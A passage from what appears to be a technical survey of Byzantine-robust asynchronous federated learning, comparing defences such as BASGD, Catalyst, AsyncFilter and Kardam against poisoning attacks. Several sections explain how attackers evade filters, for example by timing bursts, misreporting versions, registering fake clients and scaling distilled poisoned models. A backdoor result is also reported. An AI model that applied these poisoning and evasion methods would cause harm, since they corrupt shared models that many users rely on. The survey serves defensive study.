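At an attacker share of 0.2, attackers have a majority in about one buffer in 157. At a share of 1/3, they have one in about every 13 buffers. The last column matters for the median because, with ten inputs, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth values, so five Byzantine clients that all send the same huge number can move it as far as they like.

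A larger buffer helps only when Byzantine updates are a minority overall. For a buffer of 100 updates, the chance of a Byzantine majority is about 0.02% if a third of all updates are Byzantine, but about 97% if 60% are.

The calculation assumes that the attackers don't coordinate their timing. Suppose they send a fifth of all updates but hold them back and release them in bursts of six, one burst in every 30 arrivals. If each burst starts just after the server has emptied the buffer, they have a majority in one buffer in three. If they cannot see the buffer and start at random, the whole burst lands in one buffer half the time, which gives them a majority in one buffer in six. Their share of all updates is 0.2 in both cases, so even a correct limit on that share does little to limit their share of any single buffer.

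### Answering late and staying silent

The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes malicious clients that deliberately delay or avoid computation. In synchronous training, this keeps all the other clients waiting. The survey suggests down-weighting or removing clients that are repeatedly late, but acknowledges that this may exclude clients that are honestly slow. The server sees only the arrival time, so it cannot tell a slow phone from an attacker that waits.

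A fully asynchronous server doesn't wait for any client, so lateness alone does little damage. But an attacker can wait to see more updates from honest clients before choosing its own, or to release several updates together. A late update can also deviate further if the server allows for the larger spread among late updates from honest clients.

Silence is harmless when the server uses only the updates it receives, apart from the loss of that client's data. It can be serious for a method that needs to hear from everyone. Throttle, the method of Otsuka and colleagues, works in rounds that end only when every client has reported at least once. Within a round, a client's first update has weight $1/n$, and its later ones have weights $1/q$, $1/q^2$ and so on, for some $q$ above 1. If one Byzantine client never reports, the round never ends, and the total weight of each other client's updates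 stays below

$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{q-1}$$

For $n=25$ and $q=1.5$ this is 2.04. A client's twentieth repeated update has a weight of 0.0003, so training practically stops. The convergence theorem still holds, but it measures progress by the total weight applied, which by then barely grows. The server could drop a client after a deadline, but it would then have to decide how slow an honest client may be.

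### Misreporting the version

Many servers treat an update according to its staleness, for example by giving late updates less weight. If the server relies on the client to report which model version it trained on, a Byzantine client can report a recent version to gain weight. It can also report an old version to face a looser check, if the server compares late updates with one another and accepts more variation among them.

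The server can prevent both by recording which version it sent to each client. If it sent $w_{40}$ and the reply arrives when the current version is $w_{52}$, the staleness is 12, whatever the client claims. This takes one stored number per client if the server accepts only one reply per download. If clients can download several versions before replying, each download needs its own identifier, and the reply must include it.

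The server can tell from its record which version a client received, but not whether the client trained on that version or trained at all. A Byzantine client can prepare an update in advance, download the newest model and reply at once. The server then records a staleness of zero, which is correct by its own definition. Recording versions therefore prevents clients from lying about an update's age, but doesn't prevent them from reporting quickly.

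### Joining under several names

The Byzantine clients in a threat model may be real devices an attacker has taken over or fake ones the attacker has added. *AFLGuard* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) allows both. Fake clients weaken every limit that applies per client. If the server gives each client one vote and an attacker registers 1,000 accounts alongside 1,000 honest clients, the attacker has half the votes, even if every account reports at a normal rate.

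An attacker may also send updates in the name of an existing honest client. Xie and colleagues point out that a synchronous server can partly counter this by rejecting updates when the same name appears twice in a round. An asynchronous server expects each client to send many updates, so a repeated name isn't evidence of fraud. If the server judges clients by their history, the false updates can also damage the honest client's record.

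Digital signatures can stop an attacker from impersonating another client, as long as it hasn't stolen that client's key, but they don't stop it from registering new clients. Preventing that requires some control over who can join, such as a list of known organisations or a check that each account belongs to a separate device.

Zeno++ avoids the problem by ignoring identities. It tests every update against a gradient that the server computes on its own data. Its threat model allows any number of Byzantine clients, and the set of Byzantine clients can change from one step to the next. A stolen or invented identity gives the attacker no advantage under this test, but the server needs suitable data.

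### A published attack that uses timing

*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on semi-asynchronous training that combines control over timing with poisoned models. The attacker controls some clients, including at least one of the fastest, and observes how often clients take part. It can therefore estimate how stale the latest honest updates are and how much disagreement the server must tolerate from them. It keeps its poisoned models within that range, in both their distance from the current model and their error on data.

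The attacker's clients report as quickly as the fastest honest ones. Their updates have the lowest possible staleness, so a server that reduces the weight of old updates does not reduce theirs. The attacker can therefore deviate as much as a very late client while keeping the full weight of a fresh one. Comparing updates only with others of similar staleness should make this harder, because an update that deviates as much as a stale one would stand out among fresh updates.

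Pang and colleagues report that the attack lowered accuracy under three kinds of defence, which filter updates by similarity, accuracy or prediction confidence. It also did more damage than earlier attacks. The attacker did not need to know which defence the server used.

A preliminary experiment compared semi-asynchronous with fully asynchronous training. The slowest fifth of the 60 clients were malicious and used two simple attacks from step 100 of 150. The attacks did more damage in semi-asynchronous training, which Pang and colleagues attribute to slow clients having more chances to take part. But the comparison used equal numbers of server steps. A fully asynchronous server applies one update per step, so it applied only 50 during the attack period, probably few of them from the slowest clients. A semi-asynchronous server combines several updates in each step. The result therefore shows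 greater damage per server step, but not necessarily per malicious update.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker that wants its updates to stay within the spread of honest clients' updates must know or estimate that spread. Fang and colleagues define a full-knowledge attacker as one that knows every client's data and updates, as well as the server's method and its settings. A partial-knowledge attacker knows only the data and updates of the clients it controls. They test against the full-knowledge attacker because a defence that withstands it should also withstand attackers that know less.

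Papers use "partial knowledge" to mean different things, so the label alone is not enough to compare two results. Gao and colleagues define a partial-knowledge attacker as one that sees only its own clients' updates but knows the defence. Pang and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the defence, but it does know how often every client takes part.

"Full knowledge" also needs a cutoff time in asynchronous training, since honest clients are always partway through their next updates. In their theory, Otsuka and colleagues let Byzantine clients see all honest computations, but in their simulations, the attacks that rely on honest updates use only those that have already reached the server. An attacker who floods the server with a fixed vector needs none of this information, so a high update rate alone can make an attacker dangerous.

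An adaptive attacker designs its attack for the particular defence it faces. For instance, if a server rejects updates longer than some limit, the attacker keeps its updates just below that limit. A defence tested only against attacks that weren't designed for it can look much stronger than it is. In experiments by Gao and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, with a fifth of the clients malicious, Kardam's error rate was 18% when attackers reversed the sign of their updates and 90% under an adaptive attack. With ten classes, 90% is no better than guessing. SecureAFL's error rate rose only from 13% to 18%.

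In that adaptive attack, the attacker controlled the content of the updates but not their timing, because the simulation picked clients and delays at random. The malicious fifth of clients therefore sent about a fifth of the updates. An attacker adapting to an asynchronous defence would also choose when and how often to report, so these results can't show how SecureAFL performs when malicious clients flood the server with updates.

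### What the main defences assume

The table compares the assumptions behind seven methods. Zeno++ and AFLGuard test updates against the server's own data. BASGD groups updates in buffers and takes a median or trimmed mean of the buffer averages. The entries for Kardam and BASGD are based on descriptions by Xie, Fang, Otsuka, Dahan and their colleagues. A dash means that the descriptions used here do not specify the point.

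| Method | Limit on attackers | Limit on delay | Clients' data | What the server needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardam | Under 1/3 of clients, and a majority of honest updates in every short run | Yes | – | Verified identities and a record for each client |
| BASGD | Under 1/2 of clients | A known maximum for most clients | – | Several buffers |
| Zeno++ | None | None for clients, but a maximum age for the server's reference gradient | May differ between clients | Validation data close to the clients' combined data |
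| AFLGuard | None | – | May differ somewhat from the server's data | A small clean dataset |
| Dahan and Levy's method | Under 1/2 of updates at every point | Each client's longest delay is at most a fixed multiple of its shortest | Identical distribution | The latest update and a count for each client |
| SecureAFL | Fewer than $(n-1)/2$ clients | A maximum for all clients | May differ by a limited amount | Past models and past updates from each client |
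| Throttle | Under 1/2 of clients, at any reporting rate | None | Identical distribution | A count for each client, and a report from every client before a round can end |

Flooding can break some of the delay limits as well as the limits on attackers. Dahan and Levy's method allows a client's delay to vary only by a fixed factor. If Byzantine clients start flooding mid-training, an honest client's delay can rise more than tenfold, as it does between $\rho=1$ and $\rho=30$, even if its speed stays the same. Throttle drops both limits, but its proof requires all clients' data to come from the same distribution, which is rarely true of data on people's phones.

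The two methods that allow any number of attackers depend on the server's data instead. Fang and colleagues consider this data practical to collect and give the example of Google, which could gather typing data from its employees for a keyboard that predicts the next word. They also warn that AFLGuard may fail if an attacker poisons this dataset. A group of hospitals might find it harder to share even a small set of patient records, but it would know each member and could limit how often each one reports. Its server can therefore enforce a limit on the attackers' share of clients or updates, whereas an open service that anyone can join under any name would have to assume that the limit holds.

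## Collecting several updates before aggregating

A server that cannot evaluate updates individually can collect several and apply a standard robust aggregation rule. FedBuff already collects updates in a buffer, but it averages them. Fast clients, or clients that flood the server with updates, can fill most of the buffer, so replacing the average with a median isn't enough. The server also has to limit each client's share of the buffer and account for updates being computed on different model versions. Waiting for several updates slows training because the server updates the model less often.

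### BASGD: a vote for each buffer

Yang and Li (2021), in *BASGD*, divided the server's storage into $B$ buffers, each with its own group of clients. A preprint that they later extended, *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020), gives the algorithm in full. Number the clients from 0. Client $s$ then belongs to buffer $s \bmod B$, the remainder after dividing $s$ by $B$. Training works like this:

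1. A client computes a gradient on the model it last received and sends it.
2. The server adds the gradient to the average in that client's buffer. It sends the current model back at once, even if the model has not changed since the client's last download.
3. When every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the $B$ buffer averages. It makes one step with the result and empties all the buffers.
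4. If the server has made no step for a set time, it empties the buffers, spreads the clients that have recently reported evenly over them, and starts collecting again.

Reassignment stops a group of silent clients from blocking training, but it throws away every gradient already in the buffers. It can't help if fewer than $B$ clients are reporting, since at least one buffer then stays empty. If the time limit is too short, the server keeps discarding useful gradients, and if it is too long, one slow group holds up everyone else's gradients.

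All of a client's gradients go to the same buffer, so $b$ Byzantine clients can contaminate at most $b$ buffers, however often they report. Yang and Li call an aggregation rule $q$-Byzantine robust if adding the same vector to all inputs adds it to the output, and each entry of the output lies between the $(q+1)$-th smallest and the $(q+1)$-th largest of the corresponding input entries. The trimmed mean qualifies when it cuts $q$ values from each end. With $B$ buffers, the median qualifies for $q$ up to $\lfloor (B-1)/2 \rfloor$, so Yang and Li recommend $B=2b+1$ for it.

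### Ten clients, two of them Byzantine

In this example, ten clients, numbered 0 to 9, each report once. Clients 3 and 4 are Byzantine, and both send 100. The honest clients 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 send 0.8, 0.9, 1.3, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8, respectively.

| Buffers | Clients in each buffer | Buffer averages | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | {0, 5}, {1, 6}, {2, 7}, {3, 8}, {4, 9} | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 50.6, 50.4 | 1.2 |
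| 3 | {0, 3, 6, 9}, {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 8} | 25.7, 34.0, 1.1 | 25.7 |

With five buffers, at least three stay clean wherever the two Byzantine clients are, and the median stays within the range of the clean averages. With three buffers, the attackers control the median whenever they are in different buffers. Of the 45 possible pairs of clients, 33 are split this way, so two Byzantine clients chosen at random have a 73% chance of controlling the median.

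Suppose client 3 now floods the server with 100 reports. With five buffers, the average in its buffer rises from 50.6 to 99.0, but the median of the five buffer averages is still 1.2. Unlike in fully asynchronous training, flooding also can't make honest updates staler, because the server cannot step until the other buffers have filled. The flooding does harm client 8, which shares client 3's buffer and now supplies only one of the 101 gradients in it.

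With more buffers, the server waits longer between steps. Suppose client 0 needs one minute per gradient, client 1 needs two, and so on up to ten for client 9. The server then takes a step every three minutes with three buffers, every five with five, and every ten with ten. Clients never sit idle, but fast ones often send several gradients computed on the same model version. With five buffers, clients 0 and 5 share a buffer, and client 0 sends five gradients per step while client 5 usually sends one. Client 5 therefore has about a sixth of the weight in that buffer's average. BASGD weights the buffers equally, but fast clients still dominate within each buffer.

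### What the convergence result requires

Yang and Li's tighter theorem covers any rule that works in synchronous training, which they describe with two constants. Without delays, the expected inner product of the rule's output with the true gradient $\nabla f$ must be at least $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 - A_1$, and the output's expected squared length must be at most $A_2^2$. After $T$ steps, with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{LT}$, BASGD then satisfies

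$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert^2 \le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{L}{T}}\,\big(F+\tau_{\max}GA_2\sqrt b+A_2^2\big)+\frac{L^{5/2}A_2^2\,\tau_{\max}^2\,b}{T^{3/2}}\right)+A_1$$

where $F$ is again the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible one. Everything in the large bracket shrinks with more training, including the terms with the delay $\tau_{\max}$. The error $A_1$ stays. Yang and Li show that $A_1\le G^2$ under a mild condition, but the theorem already assumes that the squared gradient never exceeds $G^2$. The result is informative only for rules with a much smaller $A_1$.

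The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, bounded sampling noise, and honest clients whose expected gradients lie within a fixed distance of the true gradient. The rule must be stable, meaning that a small change in its inputs changes its output by no more than that amount. The median is stable, but Krum is not, because a tiny change in its inputs can make it select a different update. Yang and Li nevertheless list Krum among the rules that meet their two inequalities.

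The most restrictive condition is that the number of Byzantine clients plus the number of clients more than $\tau_{\max}$ steps late must not exceed $b$, so each honest client that is this late reduces the number of attackers that can be tolerated by one. In the ten-client example with two attackers, five buffers allow no such client. Seven buffers would allow one, but four of the seven would have a single client each, and the server would have to wait for all four of those clients or reassign clients to buffers.

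A more general theorem covers every $q$-Byzantine robust rule, but its bound is far looser. The bound contains the number of model parameters as a factor, about 270,000 for the network in Yang and Li's image experiments, and a delay term that never shrinks. The delay term seems avoidable, because it arises when the proof bounds the model's movement by adding up the aggregated gradients without multiplying them by the step size. With the step size restored, the term would fall as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

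### BASGDm and the experiments

BASGDm (Yang and Li, 2023) adds momentum to BASGD without changing the server's algorithm. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients, $u \leftarrow \mu u + (1-\mu)g$, with $\mu = 0.9$ in the experiments, and sends $u$ instead of $g$. If the model stayed fixed and the noise in successive gradients were independent, this would cut the variance of the noise to about 5% of its original value. That would leave much less room for attacks such as LIE, which keep malicious updates within the spread of honest ones.

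But the model keeps changing while $u$ accumulates gradients. With $\mu=0.9$, the gradients in $u$ are on average nine of the client's own reports old. If a client's gradients are always five steps late, their average staleness in $u$ is 50 steps. Momentum therefore reduces the part of the spread that comes from sampling but can increase the part that comes from delay. In the theorem for BASGDm, two delay terms carry a factor of $1-\mu$ or its square, but Yang and Li warn against reading this as a gain, because $A_1$ and $A_2$ also depend on $\mu$.

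They tested both methods with 30 clients, each on its own graphics processor. In the image task the clients trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes over the data, with the training images divided among them at random. The experiment added a random delay to each client's computing time, and the slowest client probably took about three times as long as the fastest. There were either 3 Byzantine clients and 10 buffers, or 6 Byzantine clients and 15 buffers. The attackers did one of four things:

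- added random noise to their gradients;
- multiplied their gradients by −10;
- sent −6 times the average of the honest clients' latest gradients (an attack called Fall of Empires);
- used LIE.

BASGD and BASGDm reached clearly higher accuracy than Kardam under the noise and −10 attacks, and Kardam did not converge under the −10 attack. BASGDm also did best under the two attacks that use honest gradients, though all methods did about equally well when only three clients used LIE. Without an attack, plain asynchronous training was the most accurate, and accuracy fell as the number of buffers rose. In a language task with three Byzantine clients and 15 buffers, BASGD with a trimmed mean did slightly worse than Kardam under Fall of Empires and LIE, while BASGDm beat Kardam with every aggregation rule tested.

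Buffering added little time per pass. The full image run took 1,172 seconds with plain asynchronous training, 1,191 to 1,289 with BASGDm and over 1,500 with Kardam. These times compare the methods by passes over the data, and BASGDm updates the model fewer times in each pass. The claim that BASGDm resists attackers who know all honest updates appears in the preprint's abstract but not in the abstract of Yang and Li's journal version. The experiments used identically distributed data, moderate delays and no flooding, so they leave out much of what makes asynchronous training hard to defend.

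### Is BASGD asynchronous?

Yang and Li call BASGD fully asynchronous for clients, which get the latest model as soon as they report, but semi-asynchronous for the server, which updates the model only when no buffer is empty. They consider this limit necessary when the server has no data of its own. If the server updated the model after every report, Byzantine clients that reported much more often than the others could easily take over the training.

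Other papers classify BASGD according to the comparisons they make. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, treat it as an asynchronous method but say that slow clients delay it. Pang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had designed a defence specifically for semi-asynchronous training, although BASGD fits their description of such training. The server's behaviour matters more here than the clients', because the server can apply a median only after waiting for a batch of updates.

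### Catalyst: a batch from one model version

BASGD still mixes gradients from different model versions, so staleness widens the spread between its buffer averages. Catalyst, by Cox and colleagues, builds each batch only from updates trained on the latest version. The server accepts one update per client per version and waits until $2b+1$ clients have trained on the latest one. At most $b$ of these clients can be Byzantine, so honest clients always have a majority.

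The server then applies three operations from FLAME, a synchronous defence. If a local model has moved further from the shared model than the median distance, the server shortens the move to that distance. It then clusters the models by the angles between them and averages the models in the largest cluster. Clients that report before the batch is complete must wait for the next version.

A client that reports on an older version gets the newest model at once, and the server stores its late update until the next step. It then clusters the late update together with the earlier updates on the same version, so that it never compares models with different starting points. The late updates that pass enter the new model with a reduced weight:

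$$w_{t+1} = \bar w_t + \sum_{i=t-4}^{t-1}\frac{1}{t-i}\cdot\frac{m_i}{n}\cdot\eta\,(\bar w_i - w_i)$$

Here $\bar w_t$ is the filtered average from the current batch, $m_i$ is the number of late updates on version $i$, and $\bar w_i$ is their filtered average. The formula covers the four previous versions, as in the experiments. Cox and colleagues print a minus sign before the sum, which would undo the late clients' progress. The plus sign here matches their formula for ordinary asynchronous training.

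This rule gives late updates very little weight. In the MNIST experiment, $n$ is 40, $b$ is 10 and $\eta$ is 0.05. If all 21 updates in a batch pass the filter, each has a weight of 1/21. An update one version late has a weight of $0.05/40$, which is about 38 times smaller. Cox and colleagues do report that, when $b$ was small compared with $n$, Catalyst was more accurate than a version of FLAME that ignored late updates. But if slow clients hold data that no other clients have, the model may not learn it from updates with such small weights.

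In the ten-client example with $b=2$, Catalyst waits for five clients. The five fastest need one to five minutes each, so the server takes a step every five minutes, as BASGD does with five buffers. These five clients spend on average 40% of that time waiting. The other five need six minutes or more, so their updates are nearly always late.

Byzantine clients can do more damage by not reporting. Cox and colleagues say that Catalyst needs at least $2b+1$ clients, which is enough for an honest majority in the batch. But if all $b$ Byzantine clients stop reporting, the server can complete a batch only if there are at least $2b+1$ honest clients, or $3b+1$ clients in all. With ten clients and $b=4$, the server would wait forever, because it needs nine reports and only six clients are honest.

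Clustering is also risky when clients' data differ. Suppose 11 honest updates split into clusters of six and five, while ten Byzantine clients all send the same vector. The Byzantine cluster is then the largest. The server can reject clusters with fewer than 11 updates, but here that would reject all three.

### How Catalyst and BASGD compared

Cox and colleagues tested the methods with 40 clients, 10 of which were Byzantine in the runs with an attack. Computing times followed a normal distribution with a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, so the slowest client probably took about two and a half times as long as the fastest. Data differed between clients in the image tasks. The attackers sent either random vectors or their own updates multiplied by −10. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first for MNIST after 750 seconds and then for CIFAR-10 after 7,000 seconds. An asterisk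 marks runs that stopped early.

| Method | No attack | Random vectors | Updates times −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAsync | 62.1 / 50.4 | 25.5 / 10.0* | 10.0 / 10.0* |
| Kardam | 92.0 / 64.8 | 48.0* / 10.0* | 36.0* / 10.1* |
| BASGD | 66.9 / 42.8 | 86.8 / 55.5 | 82.0 / 39.3 |
| Catalyst | 89.4 / 64.6 | 92.0 / 62.2 | 92.0 / 68.7 |

Catalyst had the best result under both attacks. BASGD did much better on MNIST with attackers than without them, probably because Cox and colleagues set the number of buffers to $2b+1$. With no attackers, BASGD had a single buffer and was the same as plain asynchronous training, whereas with ten attackers it had 21. The first column therefore doesn't show how BASGD performs with 21 buffers and no attackers. All methods also used the same learning rate on each dataset, which may have suited some better than others.

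The gap was wider for a backdoor on MNIST. The attack succeeded on 98.5% of images containing the trigger under FedAsync, 34.4% under BASGD, 12.7% under Kardam and 0.5% under Catalyst. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 93.9% and 97.8% for all four. A median or trimmed mean over buffers limits how much the model can change, but a backdoor may need only a small change.

### AsyncFilter: comparing updates of the same age

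Kang and Li's AsyncFilter keeps an ordinary shared buffer and accepts updates computed on many model versions. When the buffer is full, the server groups the updates by staleness and compares each with a running average for its group. In round $t$, a new update enters that average with weight $1/(t+1)$. The update's suspicion score is its scaled distance from the average.

The server then uses 3-means clustering to divide the updates into three groups by score. It accepts the group with the lowest scores and rejects the group with the highest. It holds back the middle group, which may contain updates from honest clients with unusual data, and lets it contribute later. With only two groups, the filter rejected too many honest updates, and accuracy was lower under all four attacks tested.

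AsyncFilter was tested in the setup where FLDetector often did harm, with 20 malicious clients out of 100 and buffers of 40 updates. The server rejected updates that were 20 or more steps late. The table gives AsyncFilter's accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the difference from FedBuff without a defence.

| Dataset | No attack | GD | LIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2 (+0.2) | 93.0 (+6.4) | 95.6 (−1.3) | 93.9 (+4.9) | 97.3 (−0.1) |
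| FashionMNIST | 85.3 (−1.2) | 79.1 (+6.9) | 83.1 (−3.1) | 81.0 (+3.6) | 86.1 (+20.2) |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8 (+0.9) | 76.2 (+5.9) | 60.2 (+8.2) | 83.8 (−0.9) | 85.6 (+0.4) |
| CINIC-10 | 53.4 (−2.6) | 49.2 (+39.2) | 53.2 (+26.9) | 56.8 (+39.5) | 52.3 (+1.0) |

AsyncFilter improved accuracy in 12 of the 16 attacked cases, and its losses were small. It did less well in harder settings. With 40 malicious clients, it reached 31.3% accuracy on FashionMNIST under GD, compared with 10% for FedBuff. On CINIC-10 under Min-Sum, the filter lowered accuracy from 51.7% to 46.9%. If each arrival had a 40% chance of being malicious, malicious updates would be the majority in about 7% of buffers of 40 updates. With 20 malicious clients but extremely uneven data on FashionMNIST, AsyncFilter improved accuracy under GD and Min-Max but lowered it by 3 to 5 points under LIE and Min-Sum.

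Kang and Li also present a theorem stating that malicious updates have higher expected scores than honest ones. The theorem covers attackers that reverse the sign of their true updates, but doesn't extend to attacks designed to stay close to the honest average.

The running average is a weak point because the server updates it with every arriving update before filtering, including poisoned ones. An attacker that controls when its updates arrive could choose a staleness that few honest clients have and send enough updates to shift that group's average, making the honest updates there look suspicious. Kang and Li picked the malicious clients at random and did not test this attack. They also did not compare AsyncFilter with BASGD, and stated that the only existing countermeasures for asynchronous training were those that use server data.

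The average is flawed even without an attacker, because it combines updates from many rounds while the model keeps changing. If the server applies the formula to whole local models, as printed, the average lags far behind the current models. Suppose the lag is 10 units, and an honest and a poisoned model deviate at right angles to it by 1 and 3 units. Their distances from the average are then 10.05 and 10.44, so the poisoned model is only 4% farther away even though it deviates three times as much.

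### PoiSAFL and the extra spread in a buffer

Pang and colleagues based their PoiSAFL attack on the fact that buffered training tolerates differences among updates. Using 60 clients with identically distributed FashionMNIST data, they compared updates from one semi-asynchronous step with those from one synchronous round and found the semi-asynchronous updates more scattered. Since the data distributions were the same, most of the extra scatter probably came from staleness.

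To make its poisoned models, the attacker first inverts the loss function to train a seed model that gives wrong answers. It then uses a mixture of the true labels and the seed model's outputs as targets to train the models it will send. This technique, knowledge distillation, passes on some of the seed's harmful behaviour while keeping the new models' error low and their predictions confident. Finally, the attacker scales each model so that its distance from honest models stays within the normal range.

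The seed model makes the attack harmful but does not help it avoid detection. Distillation helps the poisoned models pass tests of error and prediction confidence, and scaling helps them pass tests of similarity. Scaling matters most against medians and clustering, because these rules are designed to accept models within the honest range. Grouping updates by version narrows that range. BASGD's buffers limit how many votes the attacker has but do not narrow the range.

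### How large should the buffer be?

The size $K$ of a shared buffer affects the attackers' chances, the speed of training and the mix of model versions. The table assumes that one update arrives per second, that each update is Byzantine with probability 1/3, independently of the others, and that the slowest client's updates would be 100 steps stale without a buffer. The last two columns give upper limits, based on the rule that a buffer divides the maximum staleness by $K$.

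| K | Chance of a Byzantine majority | Seconds per step | Maximum staleness | Versions in one buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.7% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 4.2% | 25 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.02% | 100 | 1 | 2 |

A larger buffer gives a more reliable honest majority, but the server updates the model less often. A buffer of ten can contain updates from ten different model versions. As the buffer grows further, the mix of versions narrows again, because the server takes so few steps that most clients are working on the same version. With a very large buffer, the method is close to synchronous training and has the same long waits. If the server takes larger steps to compensate for taking fewer, consecutive versions differ more, and part of the gain in agreement between updates is lost.

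The probabilities in the majority column hold only if the attackers don't flood or coordinate their reports. BASGD and Catalyst give a guarantee instead, as long as $b$ is correct and attackers cannot join under extra names. The server then needs $2b+1$ buffers or clients, and using more mainly adds delay. An operator who is unsure of $b$ risks slow training if the estimate is too high and no protection if it is too low.

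### Why secure aggregation gets in the way

All the defences above require the server to have access to individual updates or the averages of small groups. Secure aggregation is meant to prevent this, because an update can reveal something about the data behind it. The server can recover only the sum of many updates, which is not enough to compute their median. For example, 1, 1 and 10 have the same sum as 4, 4 and 4, but their medians are 1 and 4. The sum is also not enough to apply Krum, clustering or any other rule that compares inputs.

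Buffered training supplies the several updates that secure aggregation needs, but older protocols require clients to know in advance who else is in a round. *Buffalo* (Taiello, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Each client encrypts its update with a new single-use key. Special clients called assistants help the server reconstruct the combined key for a full buffer, which lets it decrypt the sum of the updates but no individual update. More than two thirds of the assistants must be honest and online.

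Buffalo also protects clients against a dishonest server, which could add up different sets of updates and send different models to different clients. Clients use hashes, signatures and commitments to check that the server added the buffered updates correctly and sent everyone the same result. Taiello and colleagues describe this problem as a lack of "robust aggregation guarantees", but they mean robustness against the server. The check still succeeds if a Byzantine client submits a poisoned update and the server adds it correctly.

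Kang and Li say that AsyncFilter can work alongside secure aggregation. It is hard to see how, because the server has to measure each update's distance from an average.

BASGD looks easier to combine with secure aggregation, since the median needs only the buffer averages. The server could run secure aggregation separately in each buffer and see $B$ sums. However, the buffers may hold too few updates to protect privacy. With $n$ clients and $2b+1$ buffers, each buffer has about $n/(2b+1)$ clients. For 1,000 clients of which 100 are Byzantine, that is about five, and the server may take a step before all five have reported. A sum over one or two clients hides very little. Larger buffers would improve privacy, but there would be fewer of them, which would weaken protection against poisoning.

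Tests that need only one update at a time are easier to run when updates are hidden. Cox and colleagues mention EIFFeL, a system that checks hidden updates and removes malformed ones without revealing the rest. Taiello and colleagues describe ELSA, which uses two servers to filter out gradients that attackers have enlarged, but consider designs with more than one server unrealistic in practice. Limiting the length of each update stops an attacker from sending −29.6 where honest clients send about 1, but it would not stop LIE or PoiSAFL, whose updates are of ordinary size.

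## Testing each update on arrival

A server that doesn't wait for a batch can check each update against earlier ones, as Kardam does, or against a gradient computed on its own data, as Zeno++ and AFLGuard do. The server already has the earlier updates, but some come from Byzantine clients, and the honest ones are noisy and out of date. Attackers can't alter the server's gradient, but its quality depends on the server's data.

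### Kardam's two filters

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, built Kardam on smoothness. If the model has barely moved, an honest gradient should not differ much from earlier ones. The smoothness constant $L$ of a neural network is unknown, so Kardam estimates it with empirical Lipschitz quotients, which divide a change in gradient by a change in model. There are two of them. The first compares a client's latest gradient $g_i$, computed on $w$, with its previous one $g_i'$, computed on $w'$:

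$$K_i = \frac{\lVert g_i - g_i'\rVert}{\lVert w - w'\rVert}$$

The second compares an arriving gradient with $g_{\text{last}}$, the one that the server applied in its previous step, which usually came from another client:

$$K_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\lVert g_i - g_{\text{last}}\rVert}{\lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert}$$

The update passes if $K_i^{\text{new}}$ is no larger than the $(n-b)$-th smallest of the clients' own quotients $K_1,\dots,K_n$. With ten clients and $b=3$, the threshold is the seventh smallest.

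Three Byzantine clients cannot raise this threshold above the largest honest quotient, because that would take four of them. They can lower it by sending nearly constant gradients, which have tiny quotients. The threshold then drops to the fourth smallest of the seven honest quotients. Damaskinos and colleagues conclude that the share of useful updates lies between $(n-2b)/(n-b)$ and $(n-b)/n$, or 57% and 70% here.

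A Byzantine client could still pass the test many times in a row and move the model a little further off course each time. The frequency filter limits this. The server lists the senders of the last $2b$ accepted updates, adds the new sender, and rejects the update if any $b$ clients together appear more than $b$ times. This ensures that at least $b+1$ of any $2b+1$ successive accepted updates come from honest clients. In the Kardam paper, the filter enforces this condition on accepted updates, and delays have no limit. Xie and colleagues instead describe it as a condition on the updates that arrive, and say that Kardam also needs bounded staleness.

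The filter in effect requires any $2b+1$ successive accepted updates to come from $2b+1$ different clients. If one client appeared twice on the list, that client and $b-1$ others would appear at least $b+1$ times in total, which the filter forbids. In the earlier example of ten clients that need one to ten minutes per update, the fastest client sends 34% of the updates, but with $b=3$ it can supply at most one of every seven accepted updates. Damaskinos and colleagues leave open whether the filter is too harsh for asynchronous training, and Bouhata and colleagues think it is.

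This rule also explains why fewer than a third of the clients may be Byzantine. As with Catalyst, the Byzantine clients can stay silent, so the server needs at least $3b+1$ clients to keep accepting updates. With nine clients and $b=3$, it could accept one update from each of the six honest clients and would then accept no more. The convergence proof requires slightly more than $3b+1$ clients.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) has clients use a similar quotient to check models from servers that may be Byzantine. It too needs fewer than a third of the servers to be Byzantine, because Byzantine servers can choose low quotients. It adds a second test on the distance between successive models, since a server could pass the first test with a model arbitrarily far from the correct ones.

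### Damping and the convergence bound

Kardam multiplies each accepted gradient by a factor $\Lambda(\tau)$, which is 1 for a fresh gradient and shrinks with staleness. With $\Lambda(\tau)=e^{-0.2\tau}$, a gradient five steps late gets a factor of 0.37, and one twelve steps late gets 0.09. Damaskinos and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with an average staleness of 12 and no attackers. Training diverged without damping and converged with it.

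However, their convergence theorem divides the step size by the average damping factor of the gradients in the step. If the server takes a step each time a gradient arrives, that average is just the one gradient's damping factor, so the two cancel and damping has no effect. In the theorem, damping matters only when the server waits for several gradients, because it then changes their relative weights.

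The theorem also allows an error that more training doesn't remove. In the limit, it bounds the average squared gradient by $(\sigma+LD)^2$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the sampling noise and $D$ is a distance beyond which the loss slopes back towards the origin. This bound is very weak, because smoothness alone limits the gradient to $LD$ at any model within $D$ of a minimum. The proof also assumes that every honest client's expected gradient equals the true one, which excludes clients with different data.

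### Reversing the sign

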